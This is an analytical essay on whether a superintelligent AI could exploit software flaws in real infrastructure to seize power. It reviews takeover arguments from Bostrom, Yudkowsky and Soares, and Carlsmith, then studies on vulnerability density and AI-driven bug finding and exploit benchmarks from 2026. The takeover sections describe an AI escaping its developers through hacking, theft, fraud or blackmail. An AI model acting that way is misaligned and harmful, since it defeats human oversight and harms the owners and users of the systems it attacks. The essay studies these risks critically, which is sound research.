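# How exploitable is real infrastructure to an agent with superior cognition?

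## What exactly is being claimed?

Power grids, water works, banks, hospitals and telephone networks run on software, and software contains mistakes. Some of these mistakes let an outsider read, change or switch off things that the owner meant to protect. The field of computer security deals with these mistakes, which researchers look for, attackers use and software makers repair. A separate literature, on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, often relies on the assumption that an agent far more intelligent than any human would find openings in the world's computers that nobody else can find, and that these openings would give it outsized power.

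Whether that is true depends partly on facts about computers, such as how many flaws they contain, how often two people find the same one, how long fixes take and what past break-ins achieved. People have measured a good deal of this for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. We need a precise statement of the assumption before we can judge it against any measurement, and its proponents don't all state it the same way.

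### How its proponents put it

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest, a definition that Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calls "provocative but fuzzy". Bostrom's sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, hacking is on the list because it would let the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure and escape human control.

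An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, an AI would have to be substantially better at hacking than the security companies, intelligence agencies and software makers combined, along with whatever AI systems they use. Beating the world's best hacker would not be enough. An agent that met this standard would, unsurprisingly, be able to break into computer systems, but it is an open question whether superior intelligence would ever produce that much ability.

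Bostrom thinks that a large enough lead would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". He makes his strongest statement a little later in the book. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) reports it as the claim that a superintelligence might be to humans as humans are to beetles, and would foresee and evade every defence humans devise. The paper replies that a superintelligence need not be all-seeing. Benthall, who wrote to refute Bostrom, treats the step from intelligence to domination as the argument's first proposition and provisionally accepts it without examining it. He instead disputes whether a machine's intelligence could grow so fast.

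Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the more recent case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their thesis as the claim that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is "that we lose control of it". The chapter about the ensuing conflict is titled "We'd Lose", according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website. The publisher's description, which Paragraph Books reprints, says the contest "wouldn't even be close".

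The book illustrates this with a story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it. Hacking is one of several options in the story. In SuperSummary's retelling, Sable might escape through a software flaw or by exploiting corporate spies, and might pay for its computing power by theft, fraud or blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. They discuss the state of the world's defences only briefly. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* mentions humanity's "terrible track record of cybersecurity" and, in a note, points to the compromise of American telephone networks.

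The two books therefore put different weight on hacking. Bostrom singles it out as an ability that could matter greatly by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as one route in a long, open-ended list, so evidence that hacking yields less than people suppose would remove that route but leave the others to support their thesis. According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, their book leaves open, among other questions, whether such a takeover would succeed.

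Defence analysts make a version of the claim in which the danger comes from a state that owns the AI. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might be so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Mitre's written testimony defines this term, adapted from nuclear strategy, as a strike that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that a state could gain a "strategic monopoly" through AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage for the first state to reach AGI is itself dangerous because it drives a race.

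The most guarded version of the claim is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which lists hacking as one of eleven factors that could decide whether an AI seeking power would get it. Carlsmith makes two qualifications that bolder versions tend to omit. The first is that an AI's absolute skill at hacking matters less than how it would fare against the defences of its time, which may themselves use AI. The second is that "better than human" is far from "arbitrarily capable", and an AI could fall anywhere between the two.

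### From the first mistake to the last repair

The evidence uses terms from computer security, and one invented but typical example is enough to introduce most of them.

A programmer at a small company writes a component that handles forms on websites and forgets to include a check. This creates a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to forbid. It does no harm yet because nobody knows about it. Over the next four years, thousands of organisations build the component into their own systems, including a bank, a hospital, and a manufacturer that puts it in the control panels of water pumps. Most of these organisations do not know they have it.

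Then somebody finds the flaw. To use it, the finder needs an exploit, a working means of taking advantage of the flaw, and building one can take more work than finding the flaw did. The flaw is called a zero-day as long as someone holds or uses it and the company has released no fix. The name refers to the number of days the company has had to deal with it. This period may be long if the finder is a criminal or a spy. When a researcher finds the flaw and reports it, the company writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

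The company releases the patch, and the flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Anyone, including attackers, can now read about it. It is now an n-day, a public vulnerability that has a fix but remains open wherever the fix hasn't been installed. The bank installs the patch within a week. The hospital waits three months for a night when it can take the system down. The pump panels stay vulnerable until a contractor replaces them eleven years later, which removes the last instances of the flaw.

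Definitions of a vulnerability differ on borderline cases. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* defines it as a mismatch between the programmer's intentions and the program's actual behaviour, which fits the missing check well. It fits less well with an example in lecture notes from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory. Some airlines let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee, and some systems allowed this even after boarding, so a passenger could reuse one ticket for many flights. The software correctly enforced a mistaken rule. The broader definition, a mistake in a *system*, covers both cases, which matters because a clever searcher may look for bad rules as well as bad code.

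A count of software flaws alone would have given little indication of how bad the 2017 break-in at the credit bureau Equifax would be. According to *The Coming AI Hackers*, on security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, Chinese military hackers entered an Equifax consumer complaint website that March through a vulnerability in a software package called Apache Struts. Inside, they found usernames and passwords that got them into other parts of the network. Over four months, without being stopped, they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

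### Five claims in a chain

We can use these terms to state the premise as a chain of claims. The list is a reconstruction, and the claims' names are only for convenience.

1. Supply: deployed systems hold many flaws that nobody has yet discovered.
2. Discovery: greater cognition finds flaws that others miss.
3. Priority: others do not find and fix those flaws first.
4. Effect: access to computers turns into control or damage in the physical world.
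5. Permanence: the total is an advantage that rivals cannot undo.

The supply claim depends on how people write and maintain software, so it could become less true. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* points out that vulnerabilities "are not omnipresent: someone has to put them there", and asks how much of the danger would remain if software makers brought the number in important applications close to zero. The priority claim depends on what everyone else is doing. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which software makers use AI to find and patch flaws before a product ships. In that case, the missing check in the forms component would never have reached the bank. The effect claim depends on how much of the world runs without human labour. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles and electrical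 grids to be much easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour, and he expects more automation by the time such an AI exists.

The conclusion needs all five claims to be true. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why saying that every step is plausible is a poor defence of the premise.

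This kind of arithmetic has a limit, because none of the five claims is simply true or false. "Many flaws" can mean thousands or millions, and a rival might need a week or a decade to recover. Weak evidence for one claim will often shrink the advantage without eliminating it, and the result depends on which claim fails. If only permanence fails, the attacker can still do terrible damage, but its advantage then fades. If effect fails as well, the attacker can still steal data and money on a very large scale, and use the money to hire people to do physical things. If supply fails, very little of the hacking argument remains, though an AI could still seek power through persuasion, trade or invention.

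### Reach and speed

The discovery claim could mean two things. A more capable mind might have an advantage in reach, finding flaws that others would miss even with all the effort they could realistically make. Or it might have an advantage in speed, finding the same flaws as others but sooner or with fewer resources. In the example of the forms component, an AI with greater reach would notice a flaw that the company, its customers and every rival attacker would have kept missing with all their staff and tools, while an AI with greater speed would find in an afternoon the flaw that the researcher was going to report next spring.

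Proponents appeal to both faster thinking and better thinking, often without saying which. Bostrom devotes a chapter to the forms superintelligence could take, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, and distinguishes minds that think faster, minds with very many parts, and minds that think better in kind. His claim that a superintelligence would evade all human defences depends on the third kind. The same is true of the remark in *AI safety mindset* that something smarter than its designers "may come up with unforeseen clever ways" to achieve its goals, and of Carlsmith's remark that it may consider many options humans never would. Schneier's warning in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), on Schneier on Security, is mainly about speed. He expected AI to find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems as well as in computers, and to exploit them at "unprecedented speed, scale, and scope".

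Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes about the most extreme version of the argument from speed, without assuming any superpowers. It supposes an AI that can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer could do, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. Whoever built the first one could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google.

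No single copy in this scenario sees anything that a good human engineer could not. Yet several hundred million working years is more effort than any ordinary defender can put in, so by the definition just given, some of what the copies find would count as reach. Whether a finding counts as reach therefore depends on how much effort other people can put in. The AI can lose this advantage without getting any worse if the defenders acquire copies of their own. Defenders would find it harder to offset an advantage that came from a better kind of thinking.

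Taken literally, the claim that the agent can discover flaws humans miss requires it to find flaws that humans can't. If "miss" means only "have missed so far", finding them faster is enough. An attacker can also skip discovery and use an n-day, a flaw that is already public. It then has to build an exploit before the defender installs the patch, but every other attacker can try to do the same.

The priority claim almost follows from reach, since people will not repair flaws they cannot find, at least until an attack shows them where to look. If the agent has only speed, the claim depends on how often others find the same flaws and how promptly they install repairs. The effect claim requires neither reach nor speed, because a pump responds to a command in the same way whether the sender got in through a brilliant discovery or a stolen password.

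The difference between reach and speed matters most for whether an advantage lasts. Using a flaw tends to expose it, and defenders then fix it. An agent with reach can move on to another flaw that defenders cannot see, while an agent with only speed must turn its lead into something lasting before its rivals catch up. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the related point that taking over by theft requires being better at theft than the rest of the world. The outcome seemed to him to depend on "a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities".

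Speed and reach are both useful only if there are undiscovered flaws to find. Speed lets an agent find sooner the flaws that a competent searcher would eventually find anyway, and we can count these as people discover them and they enter the public record. Reach lets it find flaws that nobody else would, so we can only estimate their number indirectly.

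## How many undiscovered flaws does deployed software contain?

Security researchers have long argued about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Bruce Schneier posed the question, and Dan Geer took it up in a 2014 speech at the Black Hat hacking conference. Fixing one flaw in a program that has six removes about a sixth of what an attacker could find, but fixing one in a program that has six thousand makes no detectable difference.

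The supply claim depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, defenders can work through them, and an agent that finds them faster gets a short list of openings that shrinks with every patch. If they are dense, the agent can replace each opening it loses almost indefinitely. Researchers have to infer the density from the flaws people find.

### Does discovery slow down?

If a program's flaws run out, people should find fewer of them as it ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this slowdown in the May 2003 version of ICAT, a United States government index of vulnerabilities. He took the programs with the most recorded flaws and was able to determine when 1,391 of those flaws first shipped.

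He then followed four releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and counted the flaws found in each quarter after release. His regressions showed no significant decline for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve, but Rescorla distrusted it, because a program released in 2000 cannot have a five-year-old flaw in 2003, and this makes old flaws look rarer than they are. Even that curve implies that the number of undiscovered flaws falls slowly. He gives the half-life of a flaw as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, and his fitted exponential gives roughly 2.8. He could not rule out that the number was not falling at all, so he doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

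Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, thought ICAT was too unreliable for the job because it often failed to record that a flaw also affected older versions of a program. They instead studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care a great deal about security. Its whole history of changes is public, so they could trace each flaw back to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws they collected from May 1998 to November 2005, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. A similar share of the code was old, with 61% of the lines in the last version unchanged since the first.

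Reports of flaws in this old code did slow, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the gaps between reports implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. That would leave only about forty in roughly ten million lines of code, a low density by most standards.

I would not lean hard on the forty.

Only one of the seven models that Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably, and they sometimes had to count several related flaws as one, which makes the supply of undiscovered flaws look more depleted. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had used a smaller data set and predicted faster depletion. According to a note now on that paper, depletion starts later and goes more slowly. Better data therefore moved the estimate towards Rescorla's,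 though not all the way.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. It collected 263 flaws for OpenBSD and 1,630 for Firefox. In both, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell over time. But the rate in newly written code fluctuated without steadily improving, so developers were removing flaws from old code while adding new ones. Recent versions also look better than they are, because people have had less time to search them.

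In all of these studies, the number of flaws found depends on how hard people looked, which none of the researchers could measure. If reports halve, the flaws may be running out or the searchers may have lost interest. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and for the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that adding people uncovers more flaws, or only that it takes more people to fix a larger number of flaws.

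Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) provide the best evidence that how quickly flaws are found depends on the searchers. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, they measured how long it took for someone to disclose the first exploitable flaw, then the second, and so on, in 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, even though a new release still has all its easy flaws. The median wait for the first flaw, which they call the honeymoon, was 110 days.

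If people searched each release with constant effort and found flaws at random, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second about half the time if the supply of flaws were unlimited, and less often if it were shrinking. The observed figure of 62% is higher than either prediction, although the 700 releases share a lot of code and so are not 700 independent tests. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to become familiar with a program. They also found that 77% of the first flaws found in a release affected earlier versions, which supports this explanation. Those flaws had gone unnoticed through at least one whole release, so they were unlikely to have been the easy ones to find.

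If this account is right, an agent that could become familiar with a program in minutes would end the honeymoon between the program's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. The agent would find flaws sooner, but we could not tell from the disclosure record alone how many more it would find afterwards.

### How long flaws stay hidden

A flaw's age when it is fixed depends less on how many people are searching than the number of flaws found does. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured this age for 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. It estimated when each flaw entered the code from the history of the lines that the fix changed, and checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origins people had traced by hand.

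The average flaw had been in the code for about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code beneath Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt internet traffic. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, similarly reports that half of flaws remain unfixed for more than a year.

Flaw lifetimes provide a rough way to estimate how many undiscovered flaws a project contains. If developers introduce 50 flaws a year and each lasts four years on average, the project contains about 200 at any moment. With OpenSSL's seven-year average it would contain 350, and with Chromium's two-year average, 100. Flaws that nobody ever finds have no recorded lifetime, so these totals exclude them and the true number is larger by an unknown amount.

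The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that people will eventually find has about the same chance of being found in the coming year whether it has been in the code for one year or ten. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws fixed each year is rising, partly because the code itself is getting older. This rise would occur if developers were slowly clearing out old mistakes, but also if old code simply kept yielding flaws. Encouragingly, they found that vulnerable code survives for less time than other code, and that in some projects the gap is growing.

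Fuzzers, which feed a program semi-random inputs to see what breaks it, are good at finding memory errors, but their arrival did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of those errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues treat this as a reason for further research. It is at least a reason not to assume that a new search tool will quickly clear the backlog of undiscovered flaws.

### Estimating the pool from overlap

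Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. Suppose that one searcher finds 100 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 80, and that 20 flaws appear on both lists. The second searcher has found 20 of the first searcher's 100, or one in five. If the second searcher finds one in five of all flaws, then 80 must be a fifth of the total:

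100 × 80 / 20 = 400

Between them they have found 160 different flaws, which leaves about 240 undiscovered. The estimated total of about 400 is sensitive to luck. It would have been 533 if they had found 15 flaws in common, and 320 if they had found 25.

The calculation works only if every flaw is equally easy to find, but some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, the program might contain 240 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones. The first searcher finds 80 of the easy flaws and the second finds 60, with 20 in common, as chance would predict. Each also finds 20 of the hard flaws, almost certainly different ones because there are so many. The lists again have 100 and 80 entries with 20 in common, so the formula again gives 400, although the program contains 10,240 flaws.

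Both searchers tend to find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find, which makes the estimate of the total too low. The estimate will be too high if one searcher studies the networking code and the other the graphics code, because their lists will barely overlap. The same happens if the developers fix the flaws the first searcher found before the second one starts.

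The bias from unequal difficulty matters most for the question of superior cognition. Flaws that only a more capable agent would find add almost nothing to the overlap between two human teams' findings. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that similar teams have almost nothing left to find, but it does little to show how many flaws a much better searcher would find.

### The price of the next flaw

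In a 2020 paper, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied how adding machines affects fuzzing, using almost three hundred open-source programs. They found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in about half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each additional flaw might require doubling their number.

In a simple model, each random test has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering the easiest flaw, a one in 2,000 chance of triggering the next, a one in 4,000 chance of triggering the one after that, and so on. If a flaw has probability *p* of showing up in each test, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which becomes substantial when *n* reaches about 1/*p*. A thousand tests will probably find the first flaw, but finding the eleventh takes about a million.

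Cold Takes describes a scenario in which an AI's owners run several hundred million copies of it. Going from one copy to 300 million takes about 28 doublings. If the copies all searched a single program as a fuzzer does, and each doubling revealed ten new flaws, together they would find only about 280 more flaws than one copy working for the same time. They would find the easy flaws far faster, but each further ten flaws would require doubling the number of copies. They could find more by spreading out across many programs, because the first few flaws in each take little effort to find.

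Whether AI searchers follow this exponential rule is uncertain, because Böhme and Falk varied the number of machines but kept the fuzzer the same. A language model can read code and judge where mistakes are likely, so its chances of finding each flaw may not resemble a fuzzer's. Running the same model for longer should still bring diminishing returns if some flaws are much harder for it to find than others. Switching to a better model changes the odds for every flaw at once, and the rule does not predict what happens then. The public record from 2026 is messier than a clean test, which would give one model increasing budgets to search an unchanging program and count the confirmed flaws at each budget.

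### Firefox and curl in 2026

Early in 2026, Mozilla's engineers scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. They then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts it at over ten times the earlier figure. Shi and colleagues' 1,630 Firefox flaws average about 180 a year, so Firefox 150 alone fixed about eighteen months' worth, allowing for different ways of counting.

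The first scan evidently left many flaws in Firefox undiscovered. New code in the two releases between the scans may have added some, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 271. Anyone who saw only the older model's findings tail off could have concluded that Firefox had few flaws left.

The jump does not show that the supply of flaws is unlimited either. Firefox 150 reflects the model's first search of the program, which is when one would expect it to find the most. The same model's yield on later releases would be more informative. A steep fall would mean that Mozilla had fixed most of what this model can find, and a steady yield would favour the dense view.

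curl is a program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that its library runs in thirty billion installations. Several AI tools had already scanned the code before Mythos did, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The first Mythos scan found one vulnerability, which Stenberg rated as low severity. heise online also covered the scan in *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that people responded by calling curl one of the most scrutinised programs in existence.

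Curl turned out to have many more undiscovered flaws than it seemed to in May. Version 8.22.0 fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl itself, even though the maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. Version 8.23.0, in October, fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*), roughly a third of all the vulnerabilities in its history. The security firm Aisle, whose engineers had used AI tools on the code for about a year, found 35 of curl's published flaws.

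Part of the October figure may be a backlog from July, and the developers kept adding new code throughout. More people were also searching, with more kinds of tools. Stenberg describes researchers who feed each newly announced flaw to their models to look for similar mistakes, which would make discoveries come in clusters. Still, one scan by a very capable model had found almost nothing, and that result poorly predicted what other searchers would find over the next six months.

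The flaws are less serious than their number suggests. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating 44 of them low severity and one medium. The maintainers confirmed five, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security consequence, three as not bugs, and one as wrong. Stenberg admits the team has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. He also says many AI reports now concern odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

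Serious flaws in curl remain rare. The October release fixed one high-severity flaw, and Stenberg had published only two others at that level since 2021. Curl seems to have many trivial flaws but few of the serious ones an attacker needs to do real damage. The old question of whether flaws are dense or sparse therefore has no single answer, even for one program.

Few programs have had curl's thirty years of care, though. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings it had rated as serious and confirmed 1,094 as serious. The studies of discovery rates and lifetimes also draw on popular, closely watched software. A water pump's control panel gets much less attention, and there is little reason to think its flaws are sparser.

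## Does a more capable mind find flaws that weaker ones miss?

To test whether a more capable system finds flaws that weaker ones cannot, or only finds the same flaws faster, researchers can check whether weaker systems also find those flaws when given enough attempts. AI models suit this experiment because they can search the same code many times from a fresh start, which a human researcher cannot do.

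### Ninety-five flaws and ten inexpensive models

By July 2026, Aisle, the firm that found 35 of curl's published flaws, had credited its AI systems with 287 CVEs in 78 projects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) took 95 of these flaws from eight projects, including curl and OpenSSL, and tested whether ten inexpensive language models could find them again in code that still contained them. Five were small versions of commercial models, and anyone can download the other five.

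For each flaw, a model received the project's source code and the names of one to seven files to examine. It did not receive the CVE entry, the fix or any description of the flaw. It had four tries without further help and four more with a short model-written briefing on what the component does and where outsiders can reach it. There were 7,600 runs in total. A larger model then graded the reports without being told which model had produced them. A report counted only if it matched the known flaw on the piece of code, the cause, the condition for an attack and the consequence.

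The best of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 with the briefing and 36 without it. With the briefing, the ten models together found 84 of the flaws, including 21 that every model found. None found the remaining 11.

Whether a model found a flaw depended a good deal on luck. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw on at least one of its four tries, it missed the same flaw on another. Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four tries than in one. Using different models helped even more than repeating one. Twelve tries shared among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four tries with GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. A comparison based on single tries would therefore make weaker models look much more limited than they are.

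Repeated tries help less than simple probability would suggest, though. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that an AI model's tries at the same flaw were more alike than independent tries would be, even after allowing for the model's strength and the flaw's difficulty. An AI model that has missed a flaw several times is probably missing it for a reason, so it is more likely to miss it again.

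Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C, the language used for most operating systems and much of the internet's basic software. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% of those in PHP and only 31% of those in C. The gap remained when Simecek and colleagues compared similar mistakes. For flaws involving permissions or logins, an average of 8.1 out of ten models found each one in JavaScript, but only 3.0 found each one in C. They speculate that the evidence for a flaw in a web application is usually in the named files, while in C it often depends on what happens elsewhere in the program. If so, cheap models do worst on the kind of code that infrastructure relies on most.

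The main limitation of the experiment is that the models were told which files to examine. Those files had a median length of 911 lines, and every set contained a flaw. Someone searching a whole project does not know where to look or whether there is anything to find. The scores also depend on Aisle, which found the flaws, chose the sample and designed the scanner. No human checked the automated grading. The CVEs were public, so some of them may have been in a model's training data.

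HoF-Bench did not use any of the most capable models of the time as searchers. It therefore shows how much weak models can recover, but not how much more a strong one would have found under the same conditions. A strong model might have found anywhere from none to all 11 of the missed flaws.

### Six flaws linked to Mythos

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three much weaker models could find six flaws that public records tie to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux each contained one of the flaws, and FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, contained the other three. Each model received the file or files containing each flaw and had three tries at finding it.

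OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, succeeding in five of its 18 attempts. It also found a third by accident while looking for a different flaw in the same file. Claude Opus 4.7 found one flaw, once, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found none. The Claude result is doubtful because the paper's methods section gives that model an identifier dated May 2025, so David and Gervais may have tested the much older Claude Opus 4.

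The models submitted 53 candidate flaws in 54 attempts, and most were plausible problems elsewhere in the right file. David and Gervais conclude that the hard part was choosing which possible flaw to pursue. The test scored only whether a model found the intended flaw, so some of the other candidates may also have been real.

This experiment and HoF-Bench agree more closely than they appear to, although the weaker models look much worse here. All six Mythos-linked flaws are in C, and GPT-5.5's two out of six is close to the 31% that the typical model managed on C in HoF-Bench. Six flaws are too few for a precise rate. They are also probably harder than average, because they are flaws that Anthropic chose to publicise or that David and Gervais could trace to Anthropic.

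Three tries are also too few to show that a model cannot find a flaw. A model with a 10% chance of finding it on each independent try would miss it three times in a row 73% of the time, but would almost certainly find it within fifty tries. David and Gervais stopped each stage of an attempt after 15 minutes, whereas they report that Anthropic ran many searches in parallel and repeated them. Their experiment shows that Mythos Preview's findings are hard to reproduce in a few short attempts, but not whether this is because Mythos is a better model or because Anthropic searched more.

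### What the name of the file is worth

Weaker models do better when more of the search has already been done. Simecek and colleagues recount an earlier, much smaller test by Aisle, in which small models recovered much of the published analysis of several showcase flaws when given only the relevant code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes another test, in which researchers gave models the whole files containing the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. None of the models found either flaw, and most still failed when the researchers pointed them to the right function.

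Telling the weaker model which file to examine saves little money. In HoF-Bench, twelve tries at each of 95 tasks cost $66, or about six cents a try. At that price, four passes over a project with 10,000 files would cost roughly $2,300, which even a small criminal group could afford.

Most of the work would be in reading the results. With the briefing, the average model in HoF-Bench produced about 2.2 distinct findings per task over its four tries. At that rate, the 10,000 files would produce about 22,000 findings, and someone would have to separate the real flaws from the mistakes. The true rate could be quite different, because every file set in HoF-Bench was known to contain a flaw and the researchers did not check the findings that did not match it. Still, a cheap model could easily mention a real flaw somewhere in its findings without anyone noticing.

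Stronger models may therefore improve most at judging what is worth pursuing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a similar view. It judged Mythos Preview very good at finding flaws, but thought earlier models already were too. The clearer improvements were that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious.

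### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. To find a flaw, a searcher only has to notice that a program allows something it should not. To build an exploit, an attacker must make the program do a particular forbidden thing on a running system, often despite defences.

Claude Opus 4.6 could identify flaws but rarely exploit them. After it found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Anthropic had it try to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

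Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them help each other. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Skill at exploitation can also make minor flaws more dangerous. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with access to Mythos, reported that it could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious attack. Most of the flaws found in curl during 2026 were low-severity, and an agent that is better at exploitation might do more with flaws like these without finding new ones.

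Two academic benchmarks from 2026 measure exploitation alone by giving the model a known flaw. *ExploitGym* is the simpler to score and contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours per flaw with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Flaws exploited, defences on |
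|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

No model could have scored 898, since perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit that counts as a success, according to what the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI. The scores also reflect persistence. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor because it often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unusable. Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and Mythos Preview received some extra instructions, so small differences between companies' models mean little. These differences in testing are much too small to explain the gaps between generations.

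ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine with the engine's defences left on. Models can score up to 16 points, with partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. With automatic reminders to keep working, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos Preview built full exploits for 21 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 for two. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, though some got no further.

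As percentages, those averages are about 62% and 34%. Later models have scored higher. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports 78% for Mythos 5, and Penligent, a security vendor, reports 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again produced full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less computation. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit. Prior exposure to the answers therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. However, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means that benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

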